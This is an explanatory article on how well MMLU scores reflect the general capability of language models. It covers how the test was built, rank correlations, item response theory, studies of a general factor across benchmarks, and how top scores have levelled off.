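# How well MMLU scores represent the general capability of language models, and how the choice of benchmark changes rankings

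## What is MMLU, and what would it take for it to measure general capability?

Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, is a multiple-choice test for language models, the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots. It covers 57 school, university and professional subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. MMLU is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so different people can run it on different models and compare the results. For several years after its publication in 2020, developers used the MMLU score more than any other number to summarize a new model's ability. Many readers took the score as a measure of general capability, meaning how well a model does across the wide range of tasks people might give it. Whether that interpretation is justified depends on what the test contains and on exactly what readers take the score to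 show.

### The questions and the scoring

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) noted in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that models had matched or passed human scores on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, within a year, and had then nearly done the same on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Yet the models were still well below people at understanding language as a whole. The team therefore set out to test the knowledge that models pick up in pretraining, the long first phase of training on web pages, books and encyclopedias.

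Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination (the US admission test for graduate schools) and the US Medical Licensing Examination, and questions for undergraduate courses and readers of Oxford University Press books. Some subjects appear at more than one level. "High School Psychology" resembles the Advanced Placement exams that American high school students take, while "Professional Psychology" draws on practice questions for the psychologist licensing exam. The subjects are grouped into the humanities, the social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and "Other", which includes medicine, accounting, nutrition and miscellaneous facts.

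The collection came to 15,908 questions. Five per subject serve as worked examples, about 1,500 more are for adjusting settings, and the rest form the test. The 2020 paper reports 14,079 test questions, but the released version has 14,042, the number used in Paquin and Jain's (2026) statistical audit, *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* Every subject has at least 100 test questions, and some have many more. Paquin and Jain count 3,153 questions in the 19 STEM subjects and 10,889 in the other 38. The overall score is the share of all test questions answered correctly, so non-STEM subjects make up more than three quarters of its weight.

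Each item has four options, of which one is correct. Here is an invented item in the style of the microeconomics subject:

> A town's only bakery raises the price of a loaf by 10% and then sells 4% fewer loaves. Over this price range, demand for the bakery's bread is
>
> (A) perfectly elastic
> (B) elastic
> (C) unit elastic
> (D) inelastic

The answer is D, because sales fell by a smaller percentage than the price rose. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, on such items by giving it a line naming the subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the new item and the word "Answer". A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the team took the most probable of the four letters as the model's choice. A model that gives A 0.05, B 0.31, C 0.10 and D 0.54 earns the point, but it would earn nothing if the figures for B and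 D were swapped. There is no partial credit, the model doesn't have to explain its answer, and a probability of 0.99 on D earns no more than 0.54.

The team chose this format because it is easy to score, whereas written answers are hard to grade and had no standard metric. They also limited the test to text. As a result, MMLU has no tasks that involve writing essays, repairing software or interpreting images.

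### The first results

Random guessing gives 25%. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about the same, between 24.9% and 26.0%. The largest, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 43.9%. A model that knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 44%, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.44. The best result in the paper, 48.9%, came from UnifiedQA, a much smaller model with extra training on other question-answering datasets.

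The MMLU paper gives two human scores for comparison. Untrained workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, scored 34.5%. The better-known figure, an expert score of about 89.8%, is a rough estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile on the real exams behind the questions (around 87% for the medical licensing exam, for example) and made an educated guess where no such figure existed. The result is roughly what a group of strong specialists would score if each answered the questions in their own field, with a doctor taking the medical items and a lawyer the legal ones. A model that scores above 89.8% has therefore beaten an estimate rather than the measured score of an actual panel of experts.

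### How one score became the headline

The best models initially scored below 50% on MMLU, and the expert estimate was near 90%, so the test had room to record years of progress, which older tests no longer had. It was also broad, cheap to run and gave a single figure. Hendrycks and colleagues expected it to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". In 2024, Mai and Liang wrote in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that evaluations of virtually all language models reported MMLU prominently, as did many public leaderboards. In its reference page *MMLU*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes this wide use to the test's breadth and stability.

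Epoch AI describes the MMLU score as a headline indicator of general *knowledge*, but Paquin and Jain report that practitioners widely read it as a measure of general *capability*, which is much broader. Leading models now score near the ceiling on MMLU. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that the few benchmarks widely used in 2025 release announcements included newer tests such as GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025. But people can make the same leap from knowledge to capability with any exam-style score.

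### Three claims in one

Someone who treats MMLU as a stand-in for general capability may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that if model X scores above model Y on MMLU, X will also tend to do better on the other things people want done. This is enough for a buyer choosing between two models.

A stronger claim is that the size of the gap between two models' MMLU scores shows how far apart they are in general capability. Charts of progress over time rely on this claim, and so does anyone deciding whether ten extra points justify a higher price. If MMLU measures these gaps correctly, it also ranks the models correctly, but a test could rank every model correctly and still make a large difference look small.

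The last claim is about a model's profile, meaning what it is good and bad at. A single average cannot show this. If two subjects are of equal size, a model that scores 95% in history and 45% in mathematics has the same average as one that scores 70% in both. The 57 separate subject scores can show these differences, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommended the test partly as a way to find a model's blind spots. They found many. GPT-3 ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, and did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). We would not expect that pattern in a person, so a reader cannot assume that a model that does well in an advanced subject knows the basics.

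Subject scores are also noisier than the overall score. On a subject with only 100 items, a model whose true rate is 35% can score anywhere from about 26% to 44% by chance. Even precise scores on all 57 subjects would only describe performance on academic subjects.

### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as openness to experience. A psychologist infers it from answers to a questionnaire and has to show that the inference is sound. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models. It describes a benchmark as a task and a metric combined to represent some phenomenon, and the benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which the score is evidence for claims about that phenomenon.

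MMLU's task is answering four-option exam questions, and its metric is the share answered correctly. The phenomenon it is meant to measure is less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues say they designed the test to measure knowledge acquired during pretraining, but also that a model will need expert-level problem-solving ability to succeed at it. Validity depends on how the score is used, so MMLU could be a good measure of academic knowledge but a poor measure of general capability. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity.

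One kind of evidence that a test measures a construct is that its items cover the construct's important parts. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can do this for general ability, because every dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world and finds that a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues also argue that the makers of "general" benchmarks tend to assemble whatever is easy to get. Their case studies are GLUE and the image collection ImageNet, but the description fits MMLU fairly well. Its makers took their questions from what was free online, and they put some subjects into "Other" because free questions were scarce.

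This objection seems right against the claim that MMLU *contains* general capability, but it is weaker against the claim that MMLU *predicts* it. A licensing office can use a short eye test that contains almost none of the things a driver has to see, as long as people who read the chart well also tend to see the road well. Whether MMLU works the same way for language models is an empirical question. A narrow sample of tasks can represent the rest if models that do better on some tasks also tend to do better on very different ones.

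Two further kinds of evidence address this, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains them with mathematics benchmarks. Two mathematics tests show convergent validity if their scores correlate, and discriminant validity if they correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a test of something else, such as a history quiz. If the two mathematics tests correlated at 0.9 across a set of models and each correlated at 0.4 with the history quiz, that would support the claim that they measure a distinct mathematical ability. If all three correlations were 0.9, the tests might be measuring nothing more specific than being good at benchmarks.

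A measure of general capability should show a different pattern of correlations, because general capability is supposed to extend across unlike tasks. Suppose MMLU scores correlated at 0.9 with scores on another exam of academic facts, at 0.5 with a test of repairing software and at 0.3 with a test of office work. MMLU would then look like a knowledge test. Correlations of around 0.85 with all three would make it reasonable to interpret MMLU as a measure of general capability.

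Even then, the cause may be model size. Kearns points out that size affects results on most tasks so strongly that the "capabilities" statisticians extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for it. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know which model is better, as long as better models still score higher. It weakens the claim about profile more, because a test that mostly tracks size provides little information about how two models of the same size differ.

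### Comparing two rankings

The claim about order calls for a way of saying how closely two tests agree on the ranking of the same models. The usual tool is a rank correlation, a number from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). There are two common versions. Take five imaginary models with these scores on MMLU and on a coding test:

| Model | MMLU | Coding test | MMLU rank | Coding rank |
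|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 61 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 85 | 66 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 79 | 48 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 62 | 30 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, starts from the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. With *n* models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Four of the five models have moved by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

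Kendall's coefficient, written τ, compares how two tests rank each pair of models. Five models make ten pairs. The two tests rank eight of them the same way and two differently (A against B, and C against D). Kendall's τ is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked differently, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A τ of 0.6 means that the tests will rank two of the models, picked at random, the same way 80% of the time.

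The same data therefore give 0.8 or 0.6 depending on the coefficient, so a figure for "rank correlation" means little unless the coefficient is named. The coefficients also respond differently to a large move. If the coding test instead ranked the models B, C, A, D, E, A would drop from first to third. τ would still be 0.6 because two pairs would still disagree, but ρ would fall to 0.7 because it squares the differences in rank, which gives A's two-place drop more weight.

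The coefficient can also be high when two tests rank different models first, which is the disagreement a reader cares about. If the coding test swapped only A and B, the top model would change, but ρ would still be 0.9 and τ 0.8. Including weak models makes this worse, because nearly any test ranks them below the strong ones, and each of these easy comparisons raises the coefficient.

A correlation across many models can also rest on less evidence than it appears to, because many of the models are closely related. Paquin and Jain drew 1,000 entries from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The entries included 869 distinct models, which covered only 50 combinations of base family and size.

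### From ability to score

Neither coefficient uses the distances between scores. If model A's MMLU score rose from 88 to 98, both coefficients would stay the same. The claim about distance requires a model of how ability turns into correct answers. Item response theory provides one, and is the statistical framework behind several large exams, including the Graduate Record Examination, from which MMLU took practice questions.

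The theory gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. In the version that Paquin and Jain fit to MMLU, the chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

A model's chance of answering an item correctly depends on its ability minus the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If the item's discrimination, *a*, is 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance, one two units above has 88%, and one a unit below has 27%. The graph of this chance against ability is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Discrimination sets how steep the middle is, and therefore how sharply the item separates models just above its difficulty from models just below.

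A test score is then an average over many such curves. Take a tiny test of three items, with difficulties of −3, 0 and 1.5, and four models whose abilities are one unit apart:

| Ability | Easy item (−3) | Medium item (0) | Hard item (1.5) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 83% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 92% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 97% |

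The scores rank the models correctly, but equal steps in ability produce gains of 13, 9 and 5 points. The gains shrink because the items become too easy for the stronger models. Someone who took score differences to be proportional to differences in ability would wrongly conclude that progress was slowing. The easy item barely affects any of the comparisons.

Guessing also compresses score differences at the low end of the scale. Even a very weak model answers a four-option item correctly about a quarter of the time, but the formula above lets the probability of a correct answer fall close to 0. An extended version makes the probability range from 0.25 to 1. On the hard item, this raises the two weakest models from 0.38 and 0.62 to 0.53 and 0.72, which shrinks the gap between them from 24 points to 18.

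Paquin and Jain estimated these quantities for all 14,042 items from about 14 million answers. Item difficulties ranged from −5.00 to 7.12, while model abilities ranged from −2.02 to 3.14, so MMLU's easiest and hardest items are far too easy or far too hard to separate any of those models. The estimates look stable, since item difficulties correlated at 0.99 when they split the models into two random halves and fitted each separately.

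The simple curve rests on the large assumption that a single θ is enough to describe each model's ability. A model with a higher θ then has a better chance on every item, whatever the subject. If X is better than Y at law but worse at mathematics, one θ per model cannot describe them both, and each model needs a separate θ for each field.

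## Do models that do well on MMLU do well on other tests?

Among the models that researchers have compared, those with high MMLU scores also tend to score high on arithmetic problems, programming tasks and graduate-level science questions. Describing each model by a single level of general ability is therefore a fair first approximation, even for tests with little in common, and this is the best argument for using MMLU as a summary. But the agreement is strongest among models that differ enormously in ability, such as those released years apart, and much weaker among models of similar strength, which are usually the ones a buyer has to choose between.

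### Principal component analysis

Researchers often study agreement among many tests with principal component analysis, which replaces the separate scores with a few combined ones. They first put all the tests on one scale by subtracting the test's average from each score and dividing by the test's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A model with a standardized score of 1 is then one standard deviation above average on any test.

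The analyst next finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of test scores that spreads the models out most. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give a larger spread.) The second component is the weighted sum that spreads the models out most while being uncorrelated with the first. The analyst continues in this way until there are as many components as tests.

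For two positively correlated tests, the first component is the sum of the standardized scores and the second is their difference, each multiplied by about 0.71. A model with standardized scores of 1.5 in mathematics and 1.1 in history gets about 1.8 on the first component, which reflects its overall level, and about 0.3 on the second, which reflects its relative strength in mathematics. If the tests correlate at 0.8, the first component accounts for 90% of the total variance and the second for 10%.

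For *K* tests that all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

The first component would account for 20% of the variance in five unrelated tests, 60% if every pair of tests correlated at 0.5, and 90% if every pair correlated at about 0.875. This share mostly reflects the average correlation between the tests. Every set of tests has a first component, and in a small sample chance alone can make it large. Analysts therefore shuffle each test's scores among the models thousands of times to see how large the first component becomes when the tests have no real connection.

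Researchers call a dimension a general factor when it dominates the others and every test has a positive weight on it. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who proposed in 1904 that a general intelligence underlies people's scores on different mental tests. Some of the studies below use factor analysis, a related method that sets aside the part of each score specific to one test.

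### The evidence for a general factor

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected the scores of 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, mostly from developers' own reports. Developers rarely run every model on every benchmark, so only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores. Among eight of the benchmarks, every pair had at least five models in common, and all 28 pairs correlated positively. The average Pearson correlation, which is calculated from scores rather than ranks, was 0.82. The lowest was 0.42, between WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous words, and MATH, a test of competition mathematics. MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, correlated at 0.96.

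Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the five scores that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 90% of the variance. When Krakauer shuffled the data, the first component's share exceeded 41% in only one run in twenty.

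MMLU had the highest weight on this component, at 0.46, but the lowest weight was 0.44. These weights correspond to correlations with the component of about 0.98 and 0.93. MMLU had almost no weight on the second component, which accounted for 7% of the variance and separated GSM8K and HumanEval from MATH and GPQA Diamond. In this sample, an MMLU score was therefore an excellent guide to a model's overall level and was not tied more closely to either group of tests.

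In an earlier paper, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in a much larger sample of 591 models that were on a public leaderboard in March 2024. Scores on twelve tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Among people, mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

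However, nine of the 12 tests consisted of MMLU questions, so the study largely correlates MMLU with itself. The other three tests are better evidence. Scores on three groups of MMLU questions (law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous facts) correlated at about 0.90 with scores on WinoGrande. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.86 with HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and 0.71 to 0.75 with GSM8K. These are still high correlations for tests that look quite different from MMLU's exam questions on subjects such as medical genetics.

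*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. It measured capability with a combined score, the first principal component of models' scores on 12 benchmarks. MMLU's rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) with this combined score was 0.93 across 27 base models, which have had only their first phase of training, and 0.83 across 26 models tuned for chat.

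MMLU is one of the 12 benchmarks, which slightly raises its correlation with the total. The benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average among the chat models, so a typical benchmark would correlate at about 0.84 with the sum of all 12 and about 0.80 with the sum of the other 11. MMLU's correlation of 0.83 is close to what a typical benchmark would have with the full total. Seven of the other benchmarks correlated more strongly with the capability score among chat models. One of them, MedQA, contains only medical questions, so MMLU's coverage of 57 subjects is probably not why it correlates so well with the score.

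More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including tasks much less like exams, such as programming, following instructions and working at a computer's command line. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The benchmarks included MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, but not MMLU itself. MMLU-Pro's correlation with the factor was 0.825, the third lowest of the ten, while GPQA Diamond's was the highest, at 0.943. Squaring these correlations shows that the factor explains 68% of the variance in MMLU-Pro scores and 89% in GPQA Diamond scores. An MMLU-style test therefore isn't necessarily the best measure of a general factor, even when that factor is strong.

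Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection of 17 (15 according to another passage). If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.73 means that about 77% of model pairs will rank in the same order on two benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories (one passage reverses these two figures). The small difference is one reason Epoch AI combines its benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

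### Models released years apart

All these figures depend on which models are in the sample. Including both weak and strong models raises the correlation between benchmarks, because most tests will rank the strong ones higher. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Its results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, so its rankings are close to those of other benchmarks that cover a similar period. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

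Krakauer estimated how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from release dates. For each of the five core benchmarks, he fitted a straight line of score against date and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line, which shows how it compared with others of its time. The share of variance explained by date ranged from 47% on GSM8K to 72% on GPQA Diamond. After this correction, the average correlation was 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. MMLU still correlated at 0.76 to 0.79 with each of the other four benchmarks.

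So general progress over time explains some of the agreement but far from all of it. Correcting for that progress still leaves large differences in size and price between models released at the same time. Developers often release small, cheap models alongside large, expensive ones, and almost any test will separate these too.

### Models of similar strength

Buyers' hard choices are usually between models of similar strength. Among such models, MMLU scores correlate less with scores on other tests because the scores span a narrower range, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

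Suppose that MMLU and a coding test correlate at 0.9 across a wide range of models. MMLU scores then explain 0.9² = 81% of the variance in coding scores, leaving 19% unexplained. In a group of models whose MMLU scores spread only 30% as widely, the explained part shrinks to 0.81 × 0.3² ≈ 0.073, because variance scales with the square of the spread. The unexplained part is still 0.19, because models with the same MMLU score differ in coding as much as before. MMLU scores now explain only 0.073 / (0.073 + 0.19) ≈ 28% of the variance in coding scores, so the correlation falls to √0.28 ≈ 0.53.

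In general, if *r* is the original correlation and *u* is the new spread as a fraction of the old one, the new correlation is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

Here is what happens to the correlation of 0.9, and to the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order if scores follow a bell curve:

| Spread of MMLU scores, compared with the full sample | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
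|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.72 | 76% |
| 30% | 0.53 | 68% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 56% |

In the last row, MMLU scores predict which of two models is the better coder only slightly better than a coin toss. The tests are the same for both the 0.90 and the 0.20, and each figure is correct for its own group of models. The 0.90 is a reliable guide for comparing a 2020 model with a 2025 model, but anyone choosing among close competitors should expect a figure nearer 0.20.

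The formula assumes that the two scores follow a straight line, with the same scatter at every level. Benchmark scores flatten out near their maximum, so the exact figures will differ. But the direction of the effect isn't in doubt, and it matters when interpreting claims that the general factor is disappearing.

Krakauer makes such a claim. He divided the models into four periods and analyzed each one separately, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval:

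| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign of specialization. Until early 2024, he argues, developers all built larger models and trained them on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Then their methods began to diverge, for example when some models were trained to reason at length before answering. In the newest group, the second component was more than half as large as the first, and he suggests that it separates difficult reasoning from recall.

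The 64% figure is weak evidence because it rests on four models, which Krakauer says is too few to test. He treats the second dimension as only suggestive. In his shuffled data, with seven models and four unrelated tests, the first component reached 64% or more in one run in twenty. With four models, chance can produce even higher figures.

The fall between the two middle periods has somewhat better support, and it also appears on the five core benchmarks, where the share went from 92% to 77%. Krakauer concludes that the models had really become less alike, because each period was too short for general progress to matter much. Range restriction could also explain the fall. Halving the spread of ability would by itself lower a correlation of 0.90 to 0.72, and he found 0.73. Average scores on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80% between these periods, which left the better models less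 room to score higher than the rest. The data are compatible with specialization, but they would look much the same if the models had only become closer in ability.

### One factor, three or eight

Other studies find several abilities instead of one. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variance. The team interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next piece of text). MMLU belonged partly to reasoning (weight 0.64) and partly to comprehension (0.45).

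The factors were correlated with each other (0.51 for comprehension and reasoning), so a general factor could still underlie them. But models that had extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modeling (−0.50). If a single ability explained all the scores, the same training should not go with gains on some tasks and losses on others. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. The language models they studied are also now several years old.

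In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), Maimon, Cohen and colleagues derived eight skills from the results of 60 models on 44 tasks, including MMLU. The skills range from understanding long documents to social and ethical judgment. Two models with nearly the same rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had clearly different skill profiles. Their overall ratings didn't show these differences, which would matter to someone with a particular use in mind.

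The eight-factor and one-factor results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the number of factors depends partly on the method. Maimon and colleagues assumed that the skills were uncorrelated, so anything all the tasks share had to appear within the separate skills. They also kept every factor above a fixed size, a rule that tends to keep too many. Krakauer shows this with six benchmarks and nine models, where the same rule would have kept a second component no larger than chance could produce.

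Negative correlations that remain after removing the general factor are weak evidence of trade-offs between skills. When Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five core benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, including those of MMLU with MATH (−0.35) and with HumanEval (−0.40). He takes this as evidence that knowledge comes at the expense of code. But the component has nearly equal weights on the five tests, so subtracting it forces each model's remainders to add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The positive correlations are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.53, so there seem to be smaller clusters of related skills beneath the general factor.

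A benchmark score reflects both a model's capability and the effects of the test, such as wrong answer keys or questions the model saw in training. Principal component analysis doesn't separate the two, so it can treat a quirk of one test as an ability. Factor analysis does separate them, but it ignores model size. Kearns accounted for both test effects and size in a three-layer statistical model, in which size influences capabilities, capabilities influence scores, and each score also has its own error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it didn't show the kind of dominant factor that ordinary factor analysis finds, which supports Kearns's point that such factors are often proxies for size. It also predicted scores on held-out tasks better than an existing method based on principal components.

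Size, at least as measured by parameter count, is only part of the explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the rank correlation between parameter count and the general factor was 0.62, so many models did better or worse than their size would suggest.

### One ability, or training for everything

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* addresses why there is a general factor. The analysis covers only models with at least eight scores and benchmarks created since 2023, which excludes MMLU. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, much less than in Krakauer's five benchmarks. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with GPQA Diamond's the highest.

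A second component was of borderline statistical significance. It had positive weights on tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on understanding video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author recognized the pattern as "Claude", so the component was named "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Anthropic had concentrated on software work, and its models were not as strong in advanced mathematics.

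Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce a large general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it gives better results on everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all the abilities at once. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in either case.

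Whether models have one deep ability matters most to someone relying on MMLU when no benchmark covers their task. If models do have such an ability, one that does better on MMLU should tend to do better on an unfamiliar task too. If benchmark scores instead rise together because of what developers chose to train for, this holds only for the tasks they chose, and a company with an unusual task would learn little from any published score.

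Epoch AI counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since investment in one area did not carry over fully to another. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is further evidence for it, though such training might also improve other skills. But early language models outperformed specialized systems on many language tasks after training on little more than ordinary web text, which is evidence against it. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that models have not seen in training, and checking whether it correlates with the general factor.

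Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, as expected if the deep view is right. But one version, in which the model has to complete a pattern of shapes in an image, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Across six models, scores on that version correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract patterns, so they were not just noise.

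With only ten models, the correlation of 0.09 could reflect anything from a fairly strong negative relation to a fairly strong positive one (about −0.57 to 0.68). The models also often misread the images, so the problem may be vision more than reasoning. That would fit the Claudiness result, where visual tasks also differed from the others. Either way, a model's rank on the usual benchmarks was a poor guide to its performance on these puzzles.

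## Can MMLU still tell strong models apart?

MMLU still separates strong models from weak ones, but it is much less useful for comparing the strongest. Their scores are now within a few points of each other, and faulty or leaked questions can shift a score by about as much.

### Scores since 2020

The best scores rose quickly for three years and then almost stopped rising. CodeSOTA, a website that compiles benchmark results, lists these milestones:

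| Listed date | Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.5% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 90.8% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 92.4% |

The score rose by 46 points in the first 39 months and by 2.4 points in the next 26. The list combines scores from several developers, so small differences may come from how each one ran the test.

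Published MMLU scores for newer models are scarce. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) reports that a search in August 2026 found no published MMLU score for four leading models: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. These models may well score above 92.4%, but no published results confirm it.

The highest MMLU score in that survey was 90.6%, for Sarvam-105B. On LLM Stats, another results website, that score ranked fifth among 100 models in June 2026. Yet Sarvam-105B is far behind the leaders on harder tests. It scored 78.7% on GPQA Diamond, against 94.1% for the best version of GPT-5.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions, it scored 11.2% with tools, against 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. Gaps this large are impossible on MMLU, because a perfect score would be only 9.4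 points above Sarvam-105B's.

### Why gains shrink near the top

Some of the slowdown comes from the S-shaped curve described earlier, on which equal gains in ability add fewer points as scores rise. We can calculate the size of this effect using odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If an item's discrimination is 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.72.

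Suppose all items are equally difficult. A model that scores 90% has 9 to 1 odds of answering an item correctly. One more unit of ability raises the odds to 24.5 to 1, or a score of 96%. That unit adds 6 points, and another would add only 2.4. A model that starts at 50% would gain 23 points from one unit.

The calculation can also be reversed to estimate the gain in ability from the change in the natural logarithm of the odds. By this measure, ability rose by 1.12 units in the year from Chinchilla to GPT-4, but by only 0.30 units in the more than two years from Gemini Ultra to GPT-5.2. These figures are rough because real questions differ in difficulty, but they suggest that the curve explains only part of the slowdown. Either the models' academic knowledge had nearly stopped improving, or something other than ability was holding their scores down.

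### How large a gap has to be

Luck also affects every score, because MMLU's items are only a sample of the questions its makers could have used. A model might do slightly better or worse on another 14,042 questions of the same kind. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a model with a score of *p* on *n* items, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 14,042 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/14,042) ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a larger standard error, √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.36 points, because chance affects both. A gap is statistically significant at the common 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 times this, or about 0.7 points.

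Sarvam-105B's lead over OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, which LLM Stats lists at 90.0%, is therefore too small to mean much. The 1.6-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 is larger than chance would normally produce.

Comparing two models question by question can reduce the score gap needed to tell them apart. Both models answer the same questions, so only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong help determine which is better. If there are *m* of these among *n* questions and the models are close, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √*m*/*n*.

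Two models that each score 90% and make their mistakes independently would differ on 18% of the items, or about 2,530. The standard error is then 0.36 points, as before. But strong models are likely to miss many of the same items. If they differed on only 6%, or about 840 items, the standard error would fall to 0.21 points and the gap needed to tell them apart would fall to 0.4. This calculation requires both models' answers to every item, which a published score doesn't include.

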